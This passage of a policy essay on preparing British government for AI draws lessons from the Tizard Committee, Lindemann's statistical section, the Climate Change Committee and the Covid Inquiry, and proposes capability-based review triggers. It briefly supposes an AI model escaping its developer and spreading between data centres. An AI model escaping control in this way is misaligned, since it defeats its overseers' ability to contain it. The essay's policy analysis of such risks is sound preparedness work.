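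The air force's commanders disliked this conclusion, but the Treasury and Neville Chamberlain, now prime minister, supported it. By November 1938 the plan had changed to 1,360 bombers and 800 fighters, which raised the number of fighters per 100 bombers from 37 to 59. The air force still planned to have more bombers than fighters.

Historians disagree about how much of this was Inskip's doing. Sean Greenwood, in a 1994 article, thought Inskip's poor reputation was unfair. George Peden's *British Rearmament and the Treasury* (1979) gives more weight to the Treasury, whose spending limits forced the services to choose. The Munich crisis of September 1938 also made air defence more urgent. Inskip needed the Treasury to win the argument, but he still had to make it because the air minister was relying on advisers who favoured bombers.

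The same review made fighting alongside allies in Europe the army's lowest priority. The government reversed this early in 1939, which left little time to equip an army for France. Inskip had accepted more risk on the continent to protect Britain from air attack, and he was right about air attack, which could have ended the war quickly.

Kanishka Narayan similarly has access to cabinet but weak powers. Inskip had the most influence when the cabinet gave him a formal review of spending and the Treasury wanted the answer.

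### The Tizard Committee

Baldwin warned MPs in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". This was reasonable at the time, because defenders had only a few minutes' warning and fighters often could not find the bombers. In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, read the ministry's 53 files on air defence and found almost no sign that anyone had asked scientists for help.

His superior, Harry Wimperis, persuaded the ministry to set up a small committee under Henry Tizard, a chemist who had been a test pilot in the First World War. Its other members included the physicist Patrick Blackett and the physiologist A. V. Hill. The committee, which had no budget and could only advise, first met in January 1935.

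Wimperis had asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio "death ray" could disable a pilot. Watson-Watt disguised the question and asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, how much radio power it would take to warm eight pints of water by a few degrees from several miles away. Wilkins calculated that it would take far more than any transmitter could produce. But he also worked out that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy for a receiver to detect it.

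Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for the air force's research, wanted a demonstration before he spent £10,000 on radar. On 26 February 1935 a bomber flew near a BBC transmitter at Daventry, and Wilkins's equipment detected it from about eight miles away. The government approved five radar stations that December and a chain of about 20 in 1937. It had evidence from each stage before it spent much more on the next.

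Tizard began working out how pilots would use the radar stations before the stations were ready. From August 1936 the air force practised interceptions at Biggin Hill, south of London. Staff tracked friendly bombers by their radio signals and treated the positions as if they had come from radar. The controllers at first struggled to work out where to send the fighters, so Tizard suggested a rule. A controller drew a line on the map between the fighter and the bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle from its own end of the line. The line and the two courses formed an isosceles triangle, so the aircraft would meet at its tip if they flew at the same speed.

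As a result, when the radar stations came into service, the air force already had a way to turn their reports into orders for pilots. Germany also had good radar in 1940 but had done much less to connect it to its fighters. Dowding, who had asked for the demonstration, led Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain.

The committee also considered what the enemy would do if radar worked. In 1936 Tizard wrote that the air force would need to find bombers at night, which required radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. Engineers needed more than four years to make it work well, so an earlier warning would have helped more than a larger budget in 1940. Squadrons had the radar in large numbers only towards the end of the German night raids in 1941.

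Tizard's success depended on the military wanting his help. In 1937 he also became chair of a committee on how science could help British bombers, but it achieved much less. Bomber Command thought its crews could already find their targets, so it had no obvious reason to ask for help. The original committee nearly broke up. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and friend of Churchill, joined in 1935 and argued for rival ideas such as dropping mines on parachutes in front of bombers. Blackett and Hill resigned in protest the next year, and the air minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

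### Lindemann's statistical section

Lindemann became much more powerful once Churchill returned to government. In 1939 he set up a statistical section for Churchill at the Admiralty, and he took it to Downing Street when Churchill became prime minister in May 1940. Its staff of about 20, including several academic economists, collected figures from departments, checked them against each other, and gave Churchill short notes and charts. The section could not give orders, but every department knew that Churchill read its work.

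Departments have good reason to present figures that support their own plans, and the section often caught them doing so. In the winter of 1940 it challenged the Air Ministry's estimate of German air strength. Churchill asked a judge, John Singleton, to examine the evidence, and Singleton concluded that Germany's advantage was only about four to three.

The section's members also helped check whether British bombing worked, which no department had much incentive to do. Bomber crews had been reporting that they hit their targets, and commanders mostly believed them. Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell, asked David Bensusan-Butt to compare the reports with 633 photographs taken during raids. In August 1941 Butt found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one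 in ten.

Cherwell was far less careful on 30 March 1942, when he sent Churchill an estimate of what bombing could do to German cities. He assumed that the average bomber would drop 40 tons of bombs before it was lost, and that each ton on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless. Britain expected to have produced 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on built-up areas, the result would be:

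10,000 × 40 × ½ = 200,000 tons of bombs

200,000 × 100 to 200 = 20 to 40 million people without homes

About 22 million people lived in Germany's 58 largest towns, so Cherwell concluded that bombing could destroy most of their homes. He thought this would break the country's spirit.

The arithmetic was correct, but the inputs were much too optimistic. Tizard thought the estimate was about five times too high, because Britain would have fewer bombers than it assumed and their crews would miss more often. Blackett thought it was six times too high. A postwar American survey estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless by 1945. The Allies had dropped well over a million tons of bombs on Germany by then, though they had aimed many of them at factories and railways.

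Cherwell also misused the evidence on morale. He cited a study of British cities that the Germans had bombed, including Hull, but the study had found no sign of panic there. The air force had already received orders that February to attack German cities, so his paper served more to defend the policy than to create it. Churchill heard Tizard's objections but preferred the advice of an old friend who agreed with him.

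Cherwell made another serious mistake in 1943, when he doubted that Germany was building a long-range rocket, partly because he thought a rocket that large would need solid fuel and would not work. The Germans used liquid fuel, and the first V-2 hit London in September 1944. Also in 1943, Churchill followed Cherwell's advice to move ships from the Indian Ocean to the Atlantic to protect British imports. Famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal around that time, and historians still argue about how much the shortage of ships contributed.

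### Radical uncertainty and shortage of time

The five bodies did not all face the same kind of problem.

| Body | Formal power | Best result | Worst failure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Imperial Defence | Advice | The War Book | No agreed war plan | Shortage of time at the outbreak, uncertainty afterwards |
| War Cabinet | Binding decisions | Fast, recorded decisions | Allowing Passchendaele | Shortage of time |
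| Inskip | Advice, with a seat in cabinet | More fighters | An army unready for France | Limited money and some radical uncertainty |
| Tizard Committee | Advice | A working system for using radar | Little help to bombers | Radical uncertainty |
| Lindemann's section | Advice to the prime minister | Exposing inaccurate bombing | The 1942 estimate | Shortage of time, sometimes mistaken for the whole problem |

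Hankey could write useful instructions for August 1914 because he knew roughly what the first week of a war would involve. The government would have to warn ships, move soldiers by train and cut the enemy's cables, and the hard part would be doing it all within days. The War Cabinet's options were also mostly familiar, though nobody knew how well each would work.

Inskip's problem was stranger, because no country had ever suffered a large bombing campaign by modern aircraft. Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), reports that planners in 1937 expected a 60-day attack to kill 600,000 people, but air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. Inskip's argument did not depend on that estimate, since a country's long-term advantages are useless if it can't survive the opening attack.

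Tizard's committee is the clearest case of radical uncertainty. In January 1935 it could not have assigned radar a probability, because its members had not yet heard of the idea behind it. The committee coped by asking an open question, funding a cheap test, and involving pilots early. It could also drop failed ideas without embarrassing a minister, because no minister had announced them.

Lindemann's section did well on problems where it could count things, such as ships, aircraft or photographs. It did worst when he used equally precise figures for something with few similar cases, such as how millions of people would behave after losing their homes. Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would have been a useful warning. A prime minister reading a page of figures may find it hard to tell which were measured and which were guessed.

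Preparing for AI involves both kinds of problem. Departments already know roughly what they would have to do if a cyberattack took down the benefits system, so they could write and rehearse a War Book for it now. Nobody yet knows how to supervise systems much more capable than people, and a list of instructions can't supply that knowledge. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a study of policy options for Europe, calls AI's path "radically uncertain" and warns against betting heavily on one outcome, which is roughly the mistake the early Committee of Imperial Defence made with Russia.

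### How AI differs from a war

By 1936 British planners knew they had to stop German bombers. They could study Germany's factories and count its aircraft, though their counts were sometimes wrong. With AI, the danger could come from a criminal group, a hostile state, or a model that escapes from a company in a friendly country, and each calls for different measures.

A known enemy also made it easier to decide when to open the War Book. In 1914 and 1939 the government had several days of obvious crisis before the fighting started. Mason doubts that Britain would get that much warning even before a modern war with another state, because the enemy would start with cyberattacks and disinformation. AI might give even less warning, as AISI's directors told Burnham in their November letter.

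Wartime governments could also count on more public consent than an AI body can. On 24 August 1939 Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which the government used to make 377 Defence Regulations, on subjects from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting. The Labour opposition supported the bill, although it wanted tougher controls on capital. Mason notes in *When war comes home* that the regulations limited free speech, the right to strike and even trial by jury. According to the University of Exeter's account of his work, the public was also more deferential then, and the government could control the spread of information.

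The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives today's ministers much weaker emergency powers than wartime ministers had. Regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and courts can review them. They can't ban strikes or create offences with prison terms of more than three months. No government has used these powers, even during Covid.

Covid showed that the public will still accept severe restrictions when it can see the danger. Parliament passed a separate law in March 2020, and most people obeyed the lockdown. But with AI, some of the most useful measures, such as shutting down a data centre before a model spreads, might have to come before anyone outside the company has seen any harm. Waiting for public demand could mean acting too late, though few people might believe a government that acted on a secret warning.

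Governments can build some of that consent in advance. Sweden gives its citizens a booklet on what to do in a crisis or war, and Mason wants Britain to send every household something similar. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that the United States learn from Swedish and Taiwanese civil defence to prepare for large cyberattacks. It proposes training volunteers and keeping local stockpiles, neither of which requires emergency powers.

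Ownership of the technology may be the most important difference. The British state employed Watson-Watt and Wilkins, paid for the radar stations and decided who could know about them. AISI has to ask foreign companies for access, which Tizard never had to do. Britain is also a small investor in AI. ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* puts British spending on AI sovereignty at £2 billion, while some other countries are committing hundreds of billions.

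But wartime governments also relied on private companies. Private companies ran Britain's railways in 1914, but an Act of 1871 allowed the government to take control of the railways in an emergency. A committee of railway managers had been planning for this since 1912. When war came, the managers kept running the trains, now under government direction, and the government guaranteed the companies' earnings.

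Mason argues that Britain has no comparable legal power over most of its critical infrastructure today. Parliament could create one for data centres in Britain, and the companies' engineers could help write the instructions for using it. Ministers could then order the operator of a data centre in Wales to switch off its servers, but the law would not reach copies of the same model running in California.

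## What climate institutions show

Climate change will go on for decades, whereas wartime governments prepared for an emergency that they expected to end. Many of the ministers who make decisions about climate change will have retired before anyone can tell how well those decisions worked. Britain has tried to deal with this by setting long-term targets in law and creating an independent committee to check progress. Supporters of an independent office for AI can cite that committee as a precedent. It has existed since 2008, so there is a long record of how governments have treated its advice.

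### How the Climate Change Act works

The *Climate Change Act 2008* makes the secretary of state responsible for cutting Britain's net emissions by 100% from their 1990 level by 2050, a target usually called net zero. The target was originally 80%, and Parliament raised it to 100% in 2019, as ClientEarth's *What is the Climate Change Act?* explains.

If the Act set only a 2050 target, each government could leave the work to the next. The Act therefore also requires carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total emissions over five years. Ministers must set each budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before it begins, so that companies have time to plan power stations and factories.

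For the seventh carbon budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, the Climate Change Committee, a group of independent experts, had to give its advice at least six months before the deadline of 30 June 2026. Ministers could have chosen a different figure, but would have had to publish their reasons. They accepted the Committee's headline figure, a cut of about 87%, and Parliament had voted it into law by early June, according to Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

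Ministers must then tell Parliament which policies will meet the budget. The Committee reports on progress every year, normally by 30 June, and ministers have to reply by 15 October. If the country emits more than a budget allows, ministers must explain why and say how they will make up for the excess later.

Ministers can give the Committee directions about how it does its job, but the Act bars them from dictating the content of its advice or reports. The Committee can't give ministers orders. According to *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018), it relies on political embarrassment and the threat of a court case. It had about 30 staff and spent an average of £3.7 million a year, most of it from the departments it was supposed to scrutinise. The paper calls this funding arrangement a clear shortcoming, though it found no evidence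 that the arrangement had done any harm.

### What governments did with the advice

Averchenkova and colleagues searched the record of parliamentary debates from December 2008 to May 2018 and found 856 references to the Committee. The rate rose from about seven references per 100 mentions of climate change in 2010 to 13 by 2017. Labour, in opposition for most of that time, made about 60% of the references in the Commons, and no prime minister mentioned the Committee.

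Being mentioned is weak evidence of influence, since an MP can quote a report that changes nothing. The Committee's chair, Lord Deben, sat in the House of Lords and made about 50 of the references himself. Fankhauser had been a member of the Committee, which the paper discloses. But the pattern of references still shows that the Committee gave opposition MPs figures they trusted and could use against ministers. An AI office could do the same for MPs who don't know whether to believe a department's account of its own backup systems.

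A later paper, *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), concluded that the Committee mostly acted as a "knowledge broker" and found little sign that its work had become politicised. That study stops in 2018, before the main parties fell out over net zero. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, extend the work to 2025 using more than 1,700 contributions to Parliament. This count suggests that politicians have kept citing the Committee, although it may not be comparable with the earlier study's count.

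A better test is whether governments followed the Committee's advice, and on the big targets they mostly did. Averchenkova and colleagues judged that Parliament followed the advice fully in three of five decisions between 2008 and 2016, and partly in the other two.

Governments were much less willing to accept detailed policies. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's written replies to 592 recommendations that the Committee made between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23%, or about 136, but only 2% of those, or about three, in full. Andrew Jordan, one of the researchers, had earlier found that Britain's green ministers had little effect on policy.

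The difference between targets and policies makes sense, because a minister who agrees to a cap for the 2030s gets credit now and leaves someone else to meet it, while agreeing to insulate more homes means finding the money this year. An AI preparedness office would mostly ask for things that, like insulation, need money now, so the lower acceptance rate for policies is probably the better guide to what it should expect.

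CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same study, reports that departments without a legal responsibility for climate change were more likely to reject recommendations addressed to them. This would be a problem for an AI office, because most of the preparations it recommended would fall to departments, such as health or work and pensions, that have no legal duty to prepare for AI.

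Repeating advice seems to help. Dudley and colleagues found that the government was nearly five times as likely to accept advice on preparing for climate change if the Committee had given it before. They also found that it accepted recommendations more readily when they contained no numerical targets. This may simply be because vague advice is easy to accept, so an office could achieve a high acceptance rate by asking for very little.

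A written promise is also weak evidence of what a government will do. In 2023 ministers said they were acting on 85% of the Committee's priority recommendations, but mostly through existing commitments, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *UK govt response to net zero lacks clarity, urgency*. An AI office would need to go back and test the backup system, because a department could truthfully say for years that it was working on one.

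### Climate councils in other countries

More than 40 countries now have a climate advisory body. Ecologic Institute's *Climate governance systems in Europe* mapped these bodies across 33 countries for the European Environment Agency. The agency concluded that they can act as watchdogs, provide reliable information and bring people together. Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg see signs of better policymaking and public debate in several countries with such bodies.

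The design of climate advisory bodies matters, as it did for fiscal councils. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics found that bodies with larger staffs could analyse more subjects in depth, and that councils worked better when governments had a legal duty to consider their advice and explain any refusal. In *National climate advisory bodies*, Averchenkova (2026) submitted lessons on design to the Council of Europe, which is supervising Switzerland's response to a human rights ruling on its climate policy.

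Denmark is an exception. It has one of the world's more ambitious climate policies, but according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, researchers thought its council had little influence because Danish parties make long-term commitments through agreements with each other. An agreement between Britain's main parties on AI preparedness might therefore partly substitute for an independent office, though British parties have much less practice at keeping such agreements.

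This research has limits. Most of it uses case studies and interviews, and a small group of people who favour such councils wrote much of it. As with fiscal councils, countries with strong climate councils probably cared more about the problem to begin with. Britain's emissions fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 2018, but the fall began well before the Act, so the Committee can account for only part of it.

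### What the courts enforced

Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy of October 2021, and in July 2022 the High Court ruled that it broke the Climate Change Act. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the 2033 to 2037 carbon budget. The minister who approved the strategy had not seen how much each policy would contribute, and the government had not told Parliament about the 5% shortfall. The judge gave ministers until the end of March 2023 to produce a new report.

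The government met the deadline, but campaigners went back to court and won again in May 2024. This time the judge found that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver in full, without enough information about what might go wrong. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

The judges made ministers look at the evidence before approving a plan and be honest with Parliament about its weaknesses, but did not choose any climate policies themselves. A similar law on AI could require a minister to see the results of a real test before telling Parliament that a department was ready. But getting from the first climate plan to the third took four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

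Campaigners lost a similar challenge to the government's programme for adapting to climate change. They argued that its objectives were too vague, but in October 2024 the High Court decided that the Act let ministers choose how specific to be. The programme had no equivalent of the carbon budgets, which gave judges a number to check policies against. For the same reason, a law requiring departments to restore benefit payments within three days would be easier to enforce than one requiring them to "prepare for AI".

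### Audits of climate preparedness

The Committee's reports on adapting to floods, heatwaves and other effects of climate change are the closest thing Britain has to the proposed AI audit. Britain produces less than 1% of the world's emissions, so it can't protect itself from climate change just by cutting its own. It faces a similar problem with AI, because American companies build most of the leading models.

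Every five years ministers must assess the risks to Britain from climate change. They then publish a programme for dealing with those risks, and the Climate Change Committee audits progress on it every two years. The 2022 assessment covered 61 risks and opportunities. In *Climate change has arrived yet the country is still strikingly unprepared* (2023), the Committee called the previous ten years a "lost decade" for preparation.

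The Climate Change Committee published its next audit, *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025), after Labour had replaced the Conservatives. Carbon Brief reported that the Committee measured progress on 46 outcomes, such as better healthcare during heatwaves, and rated progress on none of them as "good". In *The country is not prepared for climate impacts, say advisors*, the Committee noted that the change of government had made no difference.

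In November 2026 the Commons ESNZ Committee, which scrutinises energy and climate policy, was still complaining that ministers had not acted on this advice. The MPs also thought the government's way of working was failing on problems that involve several departments.

Ministers accepted about 27% of the Committee's adaptation recommendations between 2015 and 2020, compared with about 22% of its advice on cutting emissions between 2009 and 2020. Despite the slightly higher acceptance rate, the later audits found little progress on adaptation. An AI office with a legal right to inspect departments and publish its findings could easily produce excellent reports while the country remained unprepared.

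Adaptation also had a weak start. The original draft of the climate bill gave the Committee no role in adaptation, but Parliament added one against the government's wishes, according to the Institute for Government. Members who work on adaptation are paid less than those who work on emissions. In 2018 the Committee had five staff for adaptation and about 20 for emissions. The institute wants the National Audit Office and several committees of MPs to follow up the Committee's findings, to make them harder for departments to ignore.

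Another gap in the Act is that ministers can order public bodies and utilities, such as water companies, to report on how well they are preparing for climate change, but cannot order government departments to do so. An AI law should avoid this gap, because an AI office would need to start with the departments.

### The Conservative promise to repeal the Act

The Climate Change Act passed almost unanimously in 2008 and has lasted through eight prime ministers. A Conservative government raised its target to net zero in 2019. In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025) disputes her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, but a future majority could repeal the Act despite such objections.

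The party has since hardened its position. In July 2026 Badenoch said that former MPs who still believed in net zero targets could not stand for the party again, according to Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026), a hostile account that quotes her Telegraph interview. Bright, another critic, reported in *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (2026) that by December she was asking all candidates to commit to scrapping the 2050 target.

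The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repeal in the Commons on 2 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP, writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that Bowie's proposal would also have abolished the Committee, but that the Conservatives dropped it the night before. Heylings thought the reason might have been procedural, since the slot was meant for backbenchers and Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet.

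So far the Act has held up well. Eight months after Badenoch's promise, Parliament passed the seventh carbon budget roughly as the Committee advised. But that budget starts in 2038, and several governments could repeal or weaken it before then. Even ministers who support the target can undermine it. In March 2026 MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee warned that contradictory decisions, such as airport expansion, made net zero look like a "conditional ambition", according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

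In Australia, Tony Abbott's government abolished the Climate Commission, which had no law to protect it, the day after taking office in September 2013. It also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, but that body had its own Act, and the government could not get the votes in the Senate to repeal it. The Authority lost most of its staff, and the government largely ignored its advice for years. But it still existed in 2022, so a new government that wanted its help could rebuild it.

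A legal basis therefore makes a body hard to abolish but doesn't stop a government from underfunding it. An AI preparedness office might attract less hostility than the Climate Change Committee. Badenoch's main complaint is that climate targets make energy expensive and destroy industry, whereas checking government departments costs industry almost nothing. The office would become more controversial if its findings led to limits on AI companies.

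### Why AI is harder to plan for

Climate policymakers can measure all emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scientists convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming, so a minister can add up emissions from farms, cars and power stations. AI preparedness has no common unit, so there is no meaningful way to add a backup for the pensions system to a laboratory that monitors diseases.

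Climate policy also has a target, net zero, that officials can plan back from. Preparing for AI has no obvious end point, and a department ready for last year's models may not be ready for this year's. An AI office could still set small targets, such as a maximum time for restarting a payment system, but it would have to keep changing them.

Climate policy also moves slowly enough to be planned years ahead. A power station may run for 40 years, and delaying a report by a year rarely changes what it should recommend. AI may change too quickly for that. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every seven months over the longer record, and in less than four months recently. A length that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

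| Interval | Doublings if each takes 4 months | Growth in task length | Doublings if each takes 7 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, for a government reply | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
| One year, between annual reports | 3 | 8 times | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| Two years, between adaptation audits | 6 | 64 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Five years, for a plan or carbon budget | 15 | 32,768 times | 8.6 | 380 times |

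This calculation illustrates a planning problem and is not a forecast, because the pace could change at any time. At the faster rate, a model that can do 12 hours of one person's work today could do nearly 200 years of it five years from now. Nobody could test that claim, which is a good reason not to take the last row literally.

The planning problem doesn't depend on that row, though. Even at the slower rate, an annual report would describe models that had been overtaken by models that can do tasks more than three times as long. The yearly revisions in Ed de Minckwitz's rolling plans would fall behind in the same way.

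Some preparations stay useful for much longer than a generation of AI models. For example, being able to pay people without its usual computers would help a department whether it was attacked by a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI. Five-year plans can reasonably cover this kind of preparation, but they are much less useful for predicting what AI systems will be able to do and which defences will stop them.

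### Triggers, event reports and faster replies

A law could tie some reviews to AI capabilities instead of fixed dates. The Climate Change Act has a weak version of this idea. After the deadline for setting a carbon budget, ministers can change the budget only if the circumstances behind it have changed significantly, but the Act never requires them to reconsider it. An AI law could make the review compulsory.

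Suppose AISI found that a model could break into a realistic copy of a government payment system in at least half its attempts, without human help. The law could give the departments that run such systems four weeks to repeat their backup tests, and require the independent office to publish new scores soon afterwards. The work would begin whether or not ministers agreed that the finding was serious.

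The trigger has to come early enough for departments to finish the work. If a preparation takes *L* months and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be no higher than the dangerous task length divided by 2^(*L*/*d*). For example, suppose officials fear a model that can carry out attacks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and a better defence takes eight months to build. If the length doubles every four months, they should start when models can carry out ten-hour attacks. If it doubles every seven months, they could wait until about 18 hours, but relying on the slower rate would be foolish.

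On the faster assumption, departments would need to start work on a defence that takes two years to build when models can complete software tasks of less than 40 minutes. Models can already complete tasks many times longer. Triggers are therefore useful for preparations that take weeks or months, but departments should start slower ones now.

Tests are also less reliable than dates. Some of METR's estimates have been very uncertain. A model may pass one test and fail a similar one, or companies may refuse access to the relevant model. The law could reduce these problems by using several tests and letting AISI update them without a new vote in Parliament. It should also keep an annual report in case every test misses something.

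Some triggers could be specific events. The Climate Change Act requires a plan to make up the difference whenever the country misses a carbon budget. An AI law could similarly require a report after an AI-assisted attack stopped an essential service, a company told the government that a model had escaped, or British testers lost access to a leading model. The attack on the work and pensions department in November 2026 would probably have qualified, though investigators would first have had to say how confident they were that AI was involved.

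The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes the basic facts of an aircraft accident within about 30 days, then takes a year or more to explain the cause. An AI office could also publish a short first report, so that other departments could check for an obvious weakness without waiting for the full investigation.

Ministers would also have to reply much faster than they do on climate. The Climate Change Committee published its latest adaptation audit on 30 April 2025, and the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (UK government, 2025) came six months later. The UK government (2023) took nine months to answer the Committee's 2022 report on emissions. The Climate Change Act sets a deadline of 15 October for replies, but ministers can extend it by order.

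British law already has a faster model. When a coroner writes to an organisation about a danger that could cause more deaths, the organisation has 56 days to say what it will do. Many reply late or not at all, because they face little punishment for ignoring the letter. An AI law could give a minister 14 days to reply to urgent findings and 60 days to reply to the rest, and allow only one extension. If the minister still didn't reply, the office could tell Parliament the next day, and a committee of MPs could summon the minister to explain.

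## Which designs are likely to work

A law can require tests and quick replies, but someone still has to run the preparations, and advocates disagree about what kind of body should do it. They have to choose between authority and independence, speed and scrutiny, one focused body and work in every department, and permanence and flexibility. They must also decide whether growth and safety belong in one remit or two. The best new evidence comes from Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, which examined a state whose committees, exercises and written plan had prepared it for a different emergency.

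### The Covid-19 Inquiry

Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the Covid inquiry and published its first report in July 2024. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* says that before the pandemic, people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was well prepared. By the end of 2023, Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid. Hallett thought better preparation might have avoided some of the human suffering and financial cost.

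The 2011 national plan assumed that the next pandemic would be flu and that nobody could stop it. The plan therefore dealt mostly with the effects of the disease and gave little thought to stopping it. Ministers largely abandoned the plan once Covid arrived.

Hallett blamed this partly on the number of bodies involved. According to a briefing by NHS Providers (2024), they worked in isolation and left fundamental gaps, and she wanted fewer bodies with clearer roles. She also blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Civil Service World reported that she called it a "systemic flaw" and held ministers, officials and experts partly responsible. Frequent changes of minister and staff had made things worse, because departments forgot what they had learned from earlier exercises.

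She was judging with hindsight, and nobody can test whether a better committee would have changed the outcome of the pandemic. Countries with quite different arrangements also did badly. But the inquiry could compel witnesses and documents, so its account of how the planning went wrong is unusually well informed.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for each of the UK's four governments to have a single cabinet-level committee on emergencies, chaired by the leader or deputy leader, and a single group of senior officials to carry out its policy. It also calls for an independent body, set up by law, to assess the whole country's preparedness and recommend what capabilities it needs. According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response, a temporary version was to start within 12 months, before Parliament had time to legislate. Scottish ministers accepted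 the idea in principle.

The British government agreed "broadly" with Hallett in January 2025 but avoided committing to the independent body, which she had called the most important of her ten recommendations, according to Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Its record on the others is mixed:

- It had a single committee on resilience, but a senior Cabinet Office minister, Pat McFadden, chaired it instead of the prime minister or deputy prime minister.
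- It kept the system in which one department leads the response to each kind of emergency, though it promised the Cabinet Office a stronger role. Hallett replied that she had found "significant flaws" in that system (the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025)).
- She asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held a large one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025.
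- By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) had marked her recommendation for regular public reports on preparedness as closed.
- She wanted "red teams", outsiders who look for flaws in official plans. Officials first used one on the National Capabilities Assessment in 2026.

### Authority or independence

People who favour a powerful minister think departments will prepare if that minister makes them. In Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry Debate* (2025), the Conservative peer Baroness Finn argued that strong leadership and clear accountability would make the country resilient, and that handing responsibility to another statutory body would not. Voters can remove a minister who neglects the job, but not an auditor.

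Britain already had leaders and a flu plan before 2020. Ministers, officials and advisers mostly agreed, and nobody had the job of disagreeing. A more forceful prime minister might have carried out the same plan more thoroughly.

Outsiders can make the same mistake. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published an index of how well 195 countries could cope with an epidemic. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. The researchers were independent of both governments but relied on public information, so a country could score well for having a plan without showing that it worked. An AI auditor who only reads departments' plans could make this mistake too.

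Hallett proposed both a leader's committee and an independent body. That seems right, because a prime minister can make a department build a backup system and an auditor can find out that it doesn't work. But ministers find the committee much easier to accept. The government avoided committing to Hallett's statutory body in 2025, and in November 2026 Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee but no auditor.

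### Speed or scrutiny

Emergency purchases in 2020 support both sides of this argument. The Vaccine Taskforce skipped much of the usual process and bought well. The health department bought protective equipment without normal competition and gave priority to suppliers recommended by ministers, MPs and officials. About one in ten of those suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. The High Court later ruled that this priority treatment was unlawful.

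The department spent about £12 billion on protective equipment in the first year and wrote off £8.7 billion of it. More than half of the loss came from falling prices, which was partly bad luck. Most of the rest came from faulty, unsuitable or surplus equipment.

The vaccine team and the equipment buyers were both fast, so speed alone can't explain the difference between them. The vaccine team had specialists who understood what they were buying, and signed only a handful of contracts, which a small panel of ministers could examine. The equipment buyers dealt with thousands of offers from companies they often knew nothing about. An AI taskforce that buys a few backup systems on expert advice could therefore probably manage with light checks beforehand and an audit afterwards.

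A later audit helps less when a decision is hard to undo. If ministers shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on, patients may be harmed before anyone reviews the order. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is a good model for such cases. A minister who issues a warrant to intercept someone's messages also needs a senior judge's approval. In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant alone, but the judge must review it within three working days and can cancel it. A similar rule for AI would take ministers almost no time.

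### One body or every department

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry letter, Hallett wrote that lead departments other than the Cabinet Office had trouble coordinating the rest of government. The health department could plan for hospitals, but a pandemic also closes schools and courts. AI could affect as many services at once, which is a good argument for one body at the centre of government.

Each department still runs its own systems, and expertise at the centre can depend on very few people. The Week quoted a Politico journalist who described Kanishka Narayan as the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". The "only?" was a joke, but the cabinet would miss his expertise if he lost his job in a reshuffle.

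The government has also been adding bodies quickly, perhaps repeating a pattern Hallett described. It has set up at least eight with AI as their main job: the AI Cabinet Committee, the AI Taskforce, AISI, an economics institute, a sovereign AI unit, a unit on the future of work, a military taskforce and an incubator for government software. Any two of them can duplicate work or leave a gap between them. Before creating another, Burnham could publish a one-page list of what each body is responsible for in a crisis.

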